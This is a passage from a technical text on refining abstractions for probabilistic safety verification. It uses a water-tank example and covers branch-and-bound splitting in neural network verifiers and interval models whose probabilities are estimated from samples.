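Replaying a counterexample also becomes harder, because every path in it may be possible and the total may still be too high. Suppose the tank's wide ranges come entirely from grouping two kinds of day, and the probabilities for each kind are known. (Probabilities estimated from samples raise further problems, which a later section covers.)

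| Kind of day | Surge | Valve stuck, given a surge | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Stormy | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The abstraction has one group for the time before a surge and another for the time during it, and each group contains both stormy and cold days. The verifier takes the worst case in each group separately. It therefore combines a stormy day before the surge with a cold day during it, which gives an upper bound of 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. No day in the detailed model is stormy first and cold later, so the true worst case is 0.003.

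A surge with a stuck valve can happen on either kind of day, so the engineers have no impossible path to remove. They have to recompute the probability under the whole strategy and find where the strategy switched from one kind of day to the other.

### Splitting where the bounds differ

Game-based abstraction finds the group to split more directly. The verifier treats the model as a game between two players. One makes the choices that exist in the real system, such as which inlet to open, and the other chooses a detailed state whenever the abstraction specifies only a group.

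The verifier solves this game twice, and the first player tries to cause harm both times. The result is an upper bound on the worst-case probability when the second player also tries to cause harm, and a lower bound when the second player tries to prevent it. If these bounds leave the verdict undecided, the engineers refine a group in which the second player chose different states in the two solutions, because that choice can widen the gap between the bounds.

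For the tank, the bounds are again 0.0002 and 0.015. The second player chose different days in both groups, so both are candidates. The overflow probability could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.015 before a surge and from 0.02 to 0.30 during one. The gap is much wider during a surge, so the engineers might try that group first.

| Group split | Upper bound on overflow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.015 | Undecided |
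| Before a surge | 0.015 | Undecided |
| During a surge | 0.003 | Pass |

Splitting only the second group is enough, because each kind of day then leads to its own kind of surge. The first group can stay coarse even though its bounds still differ. Splitting only the first group doesn't help, because a stormy day could still turn into a cold one when the surge arrives.

A good score takes into account both how wide a group's gap is and how likely the system is to enter that group, because a wide gap may hardly affect the verdict if the system rarely gets there.

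Giving the two kinds of choice to different players also prevents useless refinement. Suppose the operators may open either of two inlets, one with an overflow probability of 0.001 and the other with 0.004, and the threshold is 0.002. A method that mixed the operators' choice with uncertainty from grouping would give a range of 0.001 to 0.004. The engineers could never settle the verdict by splitting the model more finely, because the range comes from a real choice. In the game, the first player picks the worse inlet in both solutions, so both bounds are 0.004 and the action correctly fails.

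### Signs that refinement is failing

The most common sign of trouble is a series of false alarms that differ only in a number. Suppose a controller pumps water into a tank one litre at a time and counts the litres. It then pumps the water out one litre at a time, counting down, and opens the lid when the count reaches zero. The harm is opening the lid while water is still inside. The first false alarm involves one litre, and the verifier rules it out by tracking whether the tank holds exactly one litre. The next involves two litres, then three, and if the tank has no size limit in the model, the series never ends. The verifier can rule out all these alarms at once by using the fact that the count always equals the number of litres in the tank.

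Several established ways of choosing new facts can miss an adequate set even if one exists (Jhala and McMillan, 2006). *Lazy Shape Analysis* (Beyer, Henzinger and Théoduloz, 2006) notes that the search may also fail to find any suitable fact even though the alarm is false. Henzinger and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program with unlimited counters, whether some finite set of facts would be enough, so there is no general test for whether to keep searching.

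McMillan suggests starting with a limited set of simple facts and enlarging it only when nothing in it can rule out an alarm. The verifier then has to try "the count equals the contents" before it moves on to "exactly four litres" and "exactly five litres". If the successive sets are suitably chosen, this method eventually proves the safety of any program that has a proof of the right form. In practice, it is useful only if a small set is enough.

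An alarm that comes back unchanged has a different cause. Henzinger and colleagues give an example in which their method refines one part of the tree and keeps an old part beneath it. The old part lacks the fact that the refinement added, so the search keeps producing the same false alarm below it forever. Discarding everything below the point of refinement solves the problem, but the search then has to repeat some work.

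Refinement can also be very slow on a finite model if each step excludes only one path. Suppose a false alarm specifies whether each of ten drain valves is open or closed, although the valves have nothing to do with the overflow. If the verifier excludes only that combination, 1,023 others remain. It should instead find which facts made the path impossible and exclude every path that conflicts with them. A useful check is to change an unrelated detail in the last false alarm and see whether the refined model still allows the altered path.

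A final partition can also be so fine that refinement has saved very little. Its fineness can be compared with that of a *bisimulation*, which groups states only if they behave identically. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and each can match every step of the other by moving to a bisimilar state. If the steps are probabilistic, both states must also have the same probability of moving into each group. The coarsest bisimulation partition preserves all the behaviour that the labels describe, so splitting it further can't improve any verdict about that behaviour.

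If the labels are the five phases of the tank example, this partition has eight groups, one more than the proof needed, because it also separates a valve stuck open from one stuck shut. A refinement loop that ends with as many groups as the bisimulation has merged only exact duplicates. If the detailed model is small enough to list, engineers can compute the bisimulation directly and skip the loop. The loop can even produce a finer partition than the bisimulation, because when it treats irrelevant states as bad, it may separate two identically behaving states just because the replay reached one and not the other.

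Large models often have too many states to list, so engineers have to watch for signs during refinement, such as the number of groups rising while the upper bound hardly changes. This can easily happen with probabilities if the method requires them to be exactly equal. Two valves that stick with probabilities of 0.100 and 0.101 are not bisimilar, and in a model full of such small differences, almost every state would need its own group. A method that works with bounds can keep the two valves together and use 0.101 for both, as long as the action's margin is large enough to cover the difference.

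## Splitting the domain by branch and bound

An action often has to be safe in a continuous range of conditions, such as every water level from empty to full. Engineers can't list these conditions one by one, and a single bound over the whole range may be too loose. Branch and bound handles the range piece by piece:

1. Compute an upper bound on harm over the whole domain, which is the set of conditions in which the action must be safe.
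2. If the bound is at or below the threshold, close the piece. It needs no more work.
3. Otherwise, compute the exact harm at a few points in the piece. If any value is above the threshold, the violation is real and the action fails.
4. If no violation turns up, split the piece in two and treat each half in the same way.
5. When no piece remains open, the action passes.

The proof is valid because every condition in the domain lies in a piece with an acceptable bound. If time runs out before every piece is closed, the whole domain remains undecided. The proof still holds on the closed pieces, so a controller could act whenever conditions fall inside one of them.

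### A proof in 15 pieces

Suppose the harm from an action is x − x², where x is a condition between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.30. The action is safe, because the harm peaks at 0.25 when x is 0.5. The verifier isn't given this peak and uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. On a piece from a to b, x is at most b and x² is at least a², so the upper bound on the harm is b − a².

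Over the whole domain the bound is 1 − 0² = 1, which is far too high because the calculation uses x = 1 in the first term and x = 0 in the second. The tank abstraction had a similar error, since it combined a stormy day before the surge with a cold day during it.

The two halves have bounds of 0.5 and 0.75, so the verifier splits both. Of the four quarters, only the first closes, with a bound of 0.25. Splitting the other three gives six pieces, each 1/8 wide, and only the last closes. Splitting the remaining five gives ten pieces, each 1/16 wide, and seven close. Splitting the remaining three gives six pieces, each 1/32 wide, and they all close.

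| Part of the domain | Width of each piece | Pieces | Highest upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 to 0.4375 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.297 |
| 0.4375 to 0.625 | 0.03125 | 6 | 0.281 |
| 0.625 to 0.875 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.297 |
| 0.875 to 1 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.234 |

The proof has 15 pieces, whereas cutting the whole domain to the finest width would take 32. The saving in computation is smaller than this suggests, because the verifier also computed bounds for 14 larger pieces before splitting them, making 29 bounds in total. Cutting the whole domain to the finest width would take 32 bounds if engineers knew that width in advance, and 63 if they found it by halving every piece in every round.

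The small pieces gather around 0.5 because the margin is smallest there. The bound b − a² equals (a − a²) + (b − a), which is the true harm at the left end of the piece plus the width of the piece. A piece therefore closes exactly when its width is no more than the margin at its left end, which is 0.05 + (a − 0.5)². At 0 the margin is 0.30, so a piece 0.25 wide can close. At 0.5 the margin is only 0.05, and repeated halving first gets below that at a width of 1/32. The small pieces extend further to the right of 0.5 than to the left because the margin is measured at each piece's left end.

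### Splitting a neural network

Much recent work on branch and bound concerns neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron is called active in the first case and inactive in the second.

If we know which neurons are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to bound. But a network with N neurons can have up to 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive neurons, too many to check one by one (Swisa and Katz, 2025, *Learning to Split*).

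Verifiers therefore enclose each undetermined neuron's output between two straight lines. Suppose a neuron's sum can be anything from −4 to 4. Its true output stays at 0 until the sum reaches 0, then rises to 4. The upper line rises from 0 to 4 over the whole range, so it allows an output of 2 when the sum is 0, although the true output is 0. The verifier can adjust the lower line's slope between 0 and 1 to get a better bound.

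An *input split* divides the range of one of the network's inputs, which usually narrows the ranges of the sums inside the network. If the neuron's sum now ranges from −1 to 4, the error at 0 falls from 2 to 0.8. If it ranges from 1 to 4, the neuron is always active, and both lines match its true output.

A *neuron split* considers two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. In each case the neuron's output is linear, so its own error disappears. Neuron splits are useful for images, which have so many pixels that halving one pixel's range hardly changes anything.

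Splitting a neuron also fixes whether its sum is positive or negative, but a simple calculation that bounds each neuron separately can't use this constraint. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to add the constraint to the calculation with an adjustable weight. Any weight of at least 0 gives a correct bound, so the verifier can search for the weight that gives the tightest one.

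### Choosing the next split

A poor choice of split can double the work without closing either case. Swisa and Katz describe a network with two inputs, x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1. Before activation, one neuron computes 2x₁ and the other computes x₁ − x₂. The network subtracts the first neuron's output from the second's, and the verifier must determine whether the result can be −0.5 or lower. If it splits the first neuron, the inactive case closes at once because x₁ is at most 0, so both neurons output 0. Splitting the second neuron closes neither case, because both contain violations.

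The simplest rule for input splits is to cut the input with the widest range, known as the longest edge. Li and colleagues describe a rule that scores each input by multiplying the width of its range by how much each unit moves the bound, then cuts the input with the highest score. Suppose the range for surges is 1 unit wide and each unit moves the bound by 3, while the range for demand is 10 units wide and each unit moves the bound by 0.1. The longest-edge rule cuts demand, but the second rule cuts surges, which score 3 to demand's 1. An input with no effect on the bound scores 0 however wide its range. Li and colleagues often prefer this second rule, though it doesn't always do better.

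BaBSR, a widely used rule for choosing which neuron to split, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching uses those estimates to shortlist splits, then tries each one and computes the resulting bounds.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also tries a second split after each candidate. It does this only for the first few splits, because a bad early choice affects every later branch. One of its scores is a × b / (a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other neurons that become determined in each half. A split that determines 9 neurons in one half and 1 in the other scores about 0.8, while one that determines 5 in each scores about 2.3. The score favours even splits because a hard half can still take a long time.

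They tested lookahead in two verifiers. In Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors, it raised the number of problems solved with BaBSR from 1,192 to 1,228 out of 2,355. The biggest improvement was on one set of 235 problems, where the number solved rose from 30 to 47. Changing one depth setting from 5 to 4 or 6 lowered that number to 36, so some of the improvement may be luck.

In α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, lookahead solved 619 of 1,072 problems, compared with 617 for filtered smart branching. Its main benefit was speed. On problems that needed splitting and had no violation, it saved an average of 15–24% of the time, depending on the network. Lookahead is worthwhile only on hard problems. In Marabou, it cut the time for one hard problem from 538 seconds to 66, but raised the time for an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

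A splitting rule can also be learned from earlier proofs. Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose splits. It first imitated existing rules, then learned from its own splits, with a penalty for those that led to a long search. They tested it on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. One set of problems was to check safety requirements, and the other was to check whether small changes to the input could change the advice. The times below count each failure as one hour, the time limit.

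| Rule | Safety: solved of 170 | Average time | Small changes: solved of 2,970 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Range most evenly balanced around 0 | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| Estimated improvement (BaBSR) | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Effect of past splits | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

The learned rule was the fastest on both sets, but the best fixed rule was only about 10% slower on the first and 6% slower on the second. Training took about two hours for each set, and the learned rule saved about 17 hours over the 2,970 problems in the second set compared with the best fixed rule. For a single proof, training would take longer than the time it saved. The choice among fixed rules mattered much more, since the worst took about twice as long as the others.

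Branch and bound can also use a false alarm, as in the previous section, to choose the split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives an example with two neurons. The first neuron's sum ranges from −2 to 18 and the second's from −4 to 4, so a rule based on overall uncertainty would split the first. But at the point where the false alarm occurs, the first neuron's upper line is off by 1 and the second's by 2, so splitting the second removes more of the error behind that alarm.

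### The 2026 verification competition

Neural network verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, which compared 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or for finding a real violation, nothing for running out of time, and −150 points for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound on graphics processors with several methods for tightening the bounds, came first, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

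In 2026, the organisers also required the input in a reported violation to satisfy the input limits exactly. Earlier rounds let it break them by a tiny amount, so in principle one tool could prove a requirement, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. Rounding can still decide cases very close to the threshold, because a computer runs the network with limited precision while many proofs assume exact arithmetic.

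The experiments by Davis and colleagues give some idea of how large a network these tools can handle. With a limit of six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN with lookahead solved 112 of 200 problems on one set of image classifiers and 130 of 200 on another. The networks for colour photographs had 14 to 32 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Many such problems involve only checking whether small changes to one image can change the network's answer.

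### When one split has to serve a whole trajectory

In a closed loop, each action a controller takes changes the state it acts on next. If a bound is slightly loose after one step, the next step starts from too large a set of states, and the error can grow.

Akinwande and colleagues built a verifier called CLIPPER for such systems. It treats all the steps as one long calculation, with a copy of the controller and the physical model for each step. The physical model may contain curved functions, such as a car's speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading. CLIPPER encloses each curved function between two flat surfaces, much as other verifiers enclose a neuron between two lines. The surfaces fit the function more closely over a smaller range of inputs.

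CLIPPER can split the starting state, the state at any later step, or a neuron. For example, it can separate trajectories in which a car's speed at step 15 is above 1 metre per second from those in which it is below. Every trajectory falls into at least one of these cases, so the proof covers them all. The split tightens both the physical model and the controller at step 15, and CLIPPER then recomputes the later steps for each case. It chooses a split by estimating, on the same scale for all three kinds, how much each option would improve the bound, and taking the best.

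CLIPPER first computes a separate range for each variable at each step. This is quick but loses relationships between variables, for example that the cars furthest along the road may also be the fastest. If the ranges don't settle the verdict, CLIPPER computes linear bounds across several steps at once, which preserve more of those relationships.

CLIPPER was compared with five other tools on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, including cruise control, an aeroplane and a robot avoiding an obstacle. Four of the requirements did not hold. For those, a tool counted as successful if it could compute the set of states the system might reach.

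| Tool | True requirements proved, of 8 | All problems solved, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 | 10 |
| CORA | 5 | 8 |
| immrax | 3 | 7 |
| OvertPoly | 3 | 4 |
| OVERTVerify | 3 | 4 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 | 4 |

The tools most similar to CLIPPER are OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which enclose the physics in a similar way but convert the whole problem into a search over yes-or-no choices. On a problem of steering a car to a target, they took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds, compared with 79 for CLIPPER and 13 for CORA. CORA was also faster on both problems with the robot, and it computed the tightest final set of states on six of the 12 problems, against two for CLIPPER. CORA can describe a slanted set of states, whereas CLIPPER outputs an upright box, which fits badly when the set rotates. No tool solved the quadrotor drone or docking spacecraft problems.

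In a test that limited CLIPPER to 96 pieces, allowing splits at any step made the final set of states 1.4 times smaller by volume for the car and 1.7 times smaller for a rotating body than splitting only the starting state. These sets have four and six dimensions, so each side was only about 8% shorter on average. The computation took 15–25% longer.

CLIPPER never split a neuron in any of these problems. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the car's controller were undetermined in the first pass. Most of the error came from the model of the physics, so splitting neurons would have been the wrong way to reduce it. A verifier that scores splits of the controller and the world model on the same scale can identify the main source of error as it runs.

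The results were weaker for a car that brakes using camera images. An earlier method had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752, more than a quarter of the whole domain. One of its methods checks whether drag alone would stop the car in time, which shows that a cell is safe without analysing the network. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining cells to require neuron splits.

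### A costlier bound or more splits

A tighter bound can make splitting unnecessary. The formula x − x² is equal to 0.25 − (x − 0.5)², in which x appears only once, so interval arithmetic can't treat it as having two different values at once. This version gives an upper bound of exactly 0.25 over the whole domain, and the proof needs one piece instead of 15. However, someone has to find the better formula first, and a large neural network may not have a simple one.

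Bounds that are quick to compute have an advantage on graphics processors, which can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. In CLIPPER, a more careful enclosure of the car's physics made the set of states at one step 3.3 times smaller before any splitting, but took seven times as long. CLIPPER uses the faster enclosure and relies on splitting to recover the lost precision.

Another option is to spend extra computation on tighter bounds for only a few neurons. Bounds on single neurons leave out some of the relationships between them, just as separate probability ranges for each region left out the relationships between regions. Bounds on groups of neurons capture more of these relationships, but the number of bounds grows quickly with the size of the group.

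Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, adapted a rule for choosing splits so that it picks two or three neurons to bound as a group. They added these bounds to Marabou before its first split and compared the results with single-neuron bounds and with group bounds for nearly all neurons. The table shows how many problems each version solved in just under four hours per problem.

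| Network | Problems | Single-neuron bounds | Group bounds for a few | Group bounds for nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers of 100 neurons | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Eight layers of 100 neurons | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Network with multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| All six networks | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Tightening a few bounds worked best overall, and tightening nearly all of them usually used up the available time. In the third row, however, the most computationally intensive method solved every problem, although it took about 6,500 seconds on average. On easy problems the single-neuron bounds were often faster, because the extra precision wasn't needed. It therefore makes sense to start with bounds that are quick to compute and to compute tighter ones only if pieces remain open.

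### When splitting has stalled

Engineers can track progress by the highest upper bound among the pieces after each round. In the x − x² example, this bound falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.28125. From the second round onwards, its distance from the true maximum of 0.25 halves each time, which shows that splitting is working.

If the threshold were exactly 0.25, the same search would never finish, even though the action is safe. One piece always starts at x = 0.5, where the margin would be 0, and its bound is 0.25 plus its width. When this problem occurs, the open pieces keep shrinking around one point while their bounds approach the threshold without reaching it. Engineers should check that point for a real violation, then try a tighter bound. If the threshold were 0.24, step 3 could find a violation at x = 0.5 in the first round.

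Splitting can still be worthwhile after one split makes the bound worse. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the bounds in α,β-CROWN through successive splits on five networks. The bound got worse in 0.1–3.4% of splits, depending on the network, because the verifier chooses the slopes of its lines again after each split. The next split usually improved the bound by more than it had worsened. A bound that hardly moves over many splits is a better sign of a stall.

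They also used the rate of improvement to predict when a piece would close. Suppose a piece's bound starts 0.80 above the threshold and is 0.60 above it after two splits. At that rate, the piece will close after eight splits in total. Their verifier jumps ahead to the predicted split and corrects the estimate if necessary, which saved 17–29% of the time on average but made the worst cases up to 17% slower. The same calculation can also reveal a stall. If two splits had lowered the excess only from 0.80 to 0.79, the predicted total would be 160 splits. Each split can double the number of open pieces, so the search would probably never finish.

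If the bound doesn't move, the verifier may be splitting a variable that doesn't affect it, such as demand in the tank example. The bound may also be loose because information is missing, such as how often the valve sticks. Tightening it then requires data rather than more splitting.

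## Splitting a model that was learned from data

In the methods described so far, the only drawback of splitting was the extra computing time, because the verifier could calculate how each piece behaves. When engineers estimate probabilities from samples, each split also divides the samples among the smaller cells. Each cell then covers a narrower set of conditions, but its estimated probabilities are less certain, so a split can raise the bound on harm instead of lowering it.

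### Interval Markov decision processes

The standard model for estimated probabilities is the interval Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions for each state, and a lowest and highest probability for each possible next state. The probabilities for each action must stay within these ranges and add up to 1. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a game. A controller picks an action, then an adversary picks any probabilities that the ranges allow, and may pick different ones the next time.

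Suppose a model of the tank moves forward one hour at a time, and the only action is to keep filling.

| Current state | Next: normal | Next: high | Next: overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0 |
| High | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Overflow | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The verifier works backwards from the last hour. Let U(s, k) be the highest probability of an overflow within k hours, starting from state s. It is always 1 for the overflow state, and 0 for the other states when k is 0. Otherwise:

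U(s, k) = the largest possible sum, over all next states t, of p(t) × U(t, k − 1)

Here p can be any set of probabilities within the ranges. With several actions, the controller would take the one with the lowest result. This is the calculation for three hours, starting from normal:

1. With one hour left, the worst case is 0.04 from high and 0 from normal.
2. With two hours left, the adversary starting from high gives overflow its maximum of 0.04. Normal must get at least 0.60, so high gets the remaining 0.36, although its own range goes up to 0.50. The result is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.04 = 0.0544. From normal, it is 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004.
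3. With three hours left, the result from normal is 0.10 × 0.0544 + 0.90 × 0.004, or about 0.0090.

The most favourable probabilities give a lower bound of about 0.0004. The threshold of 0.005 lies between this and the upper bound, so the verdict is undecided. The highest probability of going from high to overflow is currently 0.04. If more data lowered it to 0.02, the upper bound would fall to about 0.0046 and the action would pass, even with the other ranges unchanged.

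When ranges are wide only because the model groups states, splitting the right groups is enough to narrow them. *CTMCs with Imprecisely Timed Observations* (2024) gives a method that splits only the relevant parts of a time partition. Its bounds converge in the same way as when every part is split, but without the severe growth in the model. The scores Dutreix and Coogan use to choose cells also assume that refining a cell would give its exact probability, which isn't possible with a fixed set of samples.

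### Turning samples into ranges

Nazeri and colleagues learn an interval model of a system whose equations are unknown. They divide the system's conditions into cells and collect samples. Each sample consists of a starting point, a control input and the point the system reached.

A sample shows the outcome from one point, but the range has to hold for every point in the cell. The method therefore assumes a known *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that moving the starting point by a distance d moves the outcome by at most L × d if the random effects are the same. It draws a box around each outcome, large enough to contain the outcomes from every other point in the cell. If L is 2 and the farthest point in the cell is 0.5 from the sampled point, the box extends 1 unit from the outcome in each direction.

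Boxes entirely inside a destination cell count towards the lower bound on the probability of reaching it, and boxes that touch it at all count towards the upper bound. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on a proportion, then widens this range to allow for the limited number of samples.

Splitting the starting cell shrinks the boxes but leaves fewer of them to count. Splitting a destination cell makes more boxes cross a border, so fewer count towards the lowest probabilities. The limits on groups of regions described earlier recover some of the lost information. However, Gracia and Lahijanian found that some impossible combinations of probabilities remain when the groups come from a second, coarser grid. They also know of no clear way to choose the number and size of the groups.

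### Less evidence in every cell

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of how much evidence a split costs. With n samples and a chance δ of being wrong, the true probability lies within e of the observed share, where:

e = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

At 99% confidence, δ is 0.01, and 1,000 samples give a half-width e of about 0.051. If engineers split the cell into four, with 250 samples in each piece, the half-width doubles to about 0.103. If all four ranges have to hold together with 99% confidence, the chance of error for each can be only 0.25%, and the half-width rises to about 0.116.

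Dividing the chance of error among the ranges widens them much less than dividing the samples does. Nazeri and colleagues allowed for 10,000 ranges and divided a 5% chance of error equally among them. By Hoeffding's formula, each range is then only about 1.9 times as wide as it would be with the full 5%.

The loss is greater for rare events. If an event never occurs in n samples, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit at 99% confidence is about 4.6/n. Suppose the engineers watch 1,000 fills and see no overflow. The limit is 0.0046, just below the threshold of 0.005. If they divide the fills into four equal groups by weather, the limit for each group is 0.018, more than three times the threshold.

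But the lower figure covers only the average over the weather in which the fills took place. If all the risk came from one kind of weather, and a quarter of the fills took place in it, the probability in that weather could be four times as high, or about 0.018. A controller that must be safe in every kind of weather can't rely on the average unless something limits how much the risk varies with the weather.

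### When a split tightens the bound

Suppose the probability of harm can vary by at most v across a cell because of the variables that the engineers might split. An upper bound for every point in the cell is then the observed share plus e + v. Halving d variables creates 2ᵈ pieces. If the samples are evenly spread, e grows by a factor of 2^(d/2), while v halves. If every piece has the same observed share as the whole cell, the split tightens the bound only if:

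v/2 > (2^(d/2) − 1) × e

With 1,000 samples in the original cell, v has to exceed these values:

| Variables halved | Pieces | Smallest v for which splitting helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.309 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.19 |

A probability can't vary by more than 1, so halving all ten variables at once would always loosen this bound. Halving only the variable that accounts for most of the variation is much more likely to tighten it.

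In practice the pieces will have different observed shares. A piece with a lower share than the whole cell gains by the difference, so a split may let the controller act in mild conditions even if it loosens the bound in harsh ones.

Repeated splitting eventually makes things worse. This table shows e + v when v is 0.20 for the original cell and each round halves two variables.

| Cells | 1,000 samples in total | 16,000 samples in total |
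|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.251 | 0.213 |
| 4 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| 16 | 0.256 | 0.101 |
| 64 | 0.437 | 0.128 |

The best number of cells is 4 with the smaller data set and 16 with the larger one. Sixteen times as much data therefore halves the error, but only if the engineers also use smaller cells.

The amount of data needed grows rapidly with the number of variables. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) proves that the error in its estimated transition probabilities shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the amount of data and d is the number of variables. At that rate, halving the error takes 32 times as much data with two variables and 8,192 times as much with ten.

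Splitting was clearly worthwhile in an experiment by Nazeri and colleagues, who simulated a car that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They used 200 million samples, 144 cells and 121 control inputs, which gave about 11,500 samples for each cell and input, yet the guarantee was vacuous because the boxes were too large. Dividing every cell into nine pieces left only about 1,300 samples for each piece and input but produced a useful guarantee at 95% confidence. Building the model took 72 minutes. The refinement was uniform, but they kept the number of states at 144 by using the widest limits from the nine pieces for the whole cell.

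In other settings, it is best to start with an abstraction of intermediate coarseness. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) measured how much training an agent needed to succeed 95% of the time at navigating a grid. Training took longest when the initial abstraction was very coarse or very fine. This result is about learning speed rather than proof, but the cause is similar.

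Splitting a model into smaller pieces can loosen a bound even when the probabilities are known. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) gives an example in which narrower intervals increase the error because the new division removes an old border. It suggests keeping every old border when refining and conjectures that the error then goes to zero, but does not yet prove this.

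### Sharing data between cells

If a split would leave too few samples, the engineers can collect more, but only need to do so in the pieces that affect the verdict. For example, if 1,000 samples are divided evenly among four pieces, bringing one piece up to 1,000 takes 750 new samples, while bringing up all four takes 3,000. The next section covers how to choose where to sample.

Each sample can also inform more than one cell. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues, 2025) does this by assuming a known Lipschitz constant L and known limits on random disturbances. Suppose L is 1 and a disturbance can move the water level by at most 0.1. One sample started 0.2 away from the point of interest and ended at 5.0, so without a disturbance the level from that point would end between 4.7 and 5.3. Another sample started 0.1 away and ended at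 5.2, which gives a range of 5.0 to 5.4. Both ranges must hold, so the level would end between 5.0 and 5.3.

A new sample can narrow this range but never widen it. Splitting a cell doesn't leave its pieces with fewer samples, because every sample with the same control input still applies to each piece. As data arrive, the set of cells from which the controller can guarantee success only grows.

They tested this on a simulated robot that has to keep returning to a goal in a five-room flat while avoiding obstacles. Data were scarce in all the rooms at first and then arrived one room at a time. Updating the old solution took 12–19 seconds per room, compared with 79–173 seconds for solving the whole problem again. In another test, on a 25-by-25 grid with five regions of scarce data, an update took 0.09 seconds instead of 40. The refinement was local in that new data changed only some of the links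 between cells, while the grid stayed fixed.

The method guarantees success with probability 1 but doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is, which is an important limitation for safety thresholds. It could support a rule that the tank must never overflow, but it couldn't distinguish an overflow probability of 0.004 from one of 0.4.

### Factoring the model

A grid with four variables and 30 intervals for each has 810,000 cells. An ordinary interval model needs a probability range for moving from each cell to every other cell under each action. A factored model estimates the next value of each variable separately, so it needs only about 120 ranges for each cell and action.

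*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on five simulated systems. The percentages below are guaranteed lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal, at 95% confidence. Sample sizes are for each combination of cell and action. Each pair of figures lists the ordinary model first, then the factored one.

| System | Cells | Bound with 1,000 samples | Bound with 25,000 samples | Time with 25,000 samples |
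|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving mass | 2,601 | 90.1%, 91.8% | 99.6%, 99.7% | 37 s, 36 s |
| Pendulum | 40,000 | 35.0%, 49.4% | 89.3%, 90.8% | 104 s, 97 s |
| Car in a valley | 250,000 | 7.4%, 9.4% | 88.8%, 90.2% | 610 s, 558 s |
| Steered vehicle | 125,000 | 0.1%, 26.8% | 86.1%, 92.2% | 1,810 s, 1,017 s |
| Robot with friction | 810,000 | Out of memory, 50.2% | Out of memory, 86.8% | Out of memory, 8,221 s |

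The times cover building the model but not finding a controller. Factoring helped most when data were scarce and there were more than two variables. Part of the gain comes from dividing the chance of error among fewer ranges, but for the four-variable robot the paper's formula suggests this alone would save only about a quarter of the samples. The factored model also excludes any outcome in which the variables' random disturbances depend on one another.

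Even so, the robot's best bound took about 182 billion simulated samples, far more than anyone could collect from a physical tank. The grids were uniform, and adaptive division is left for future work.

The guarantee holds only if the disturbances are independent. Suppose the model predicts a 0.05 probability that the water level will surge and the same probability that the valve will jam. If the two were independent, both would happen with probability 0.0025, which is below the threshold. If the same storms caused both, the probability could be as high as 0.05, ten times the threshold. The bound would then be false, and collecting more samples of each variable separately wouldn't reveal the error.

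Models built this way are also hard to use for requirements that must hold forever. If an overflow never appears in the data, the upper limit on its probability is small but not zero. An adversary that can cause an overflow with probability 0.001 every hour will almost certainly succeed within a year. Bahmani and colleagues show that, under one of their two sets of assumptions, enough samples can make every probability range either exactly zero or entirely above zero. Their Lipschitz-based method doesn't ensure this, because it can add transitions that were never observed.

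### Meshes with cells of different sizes

Engineers who know the system's equations can use samples to propose a division into cells, then use the equations to prove that the division is accurate enough. The proof is no weaker for cells that contain few samples.

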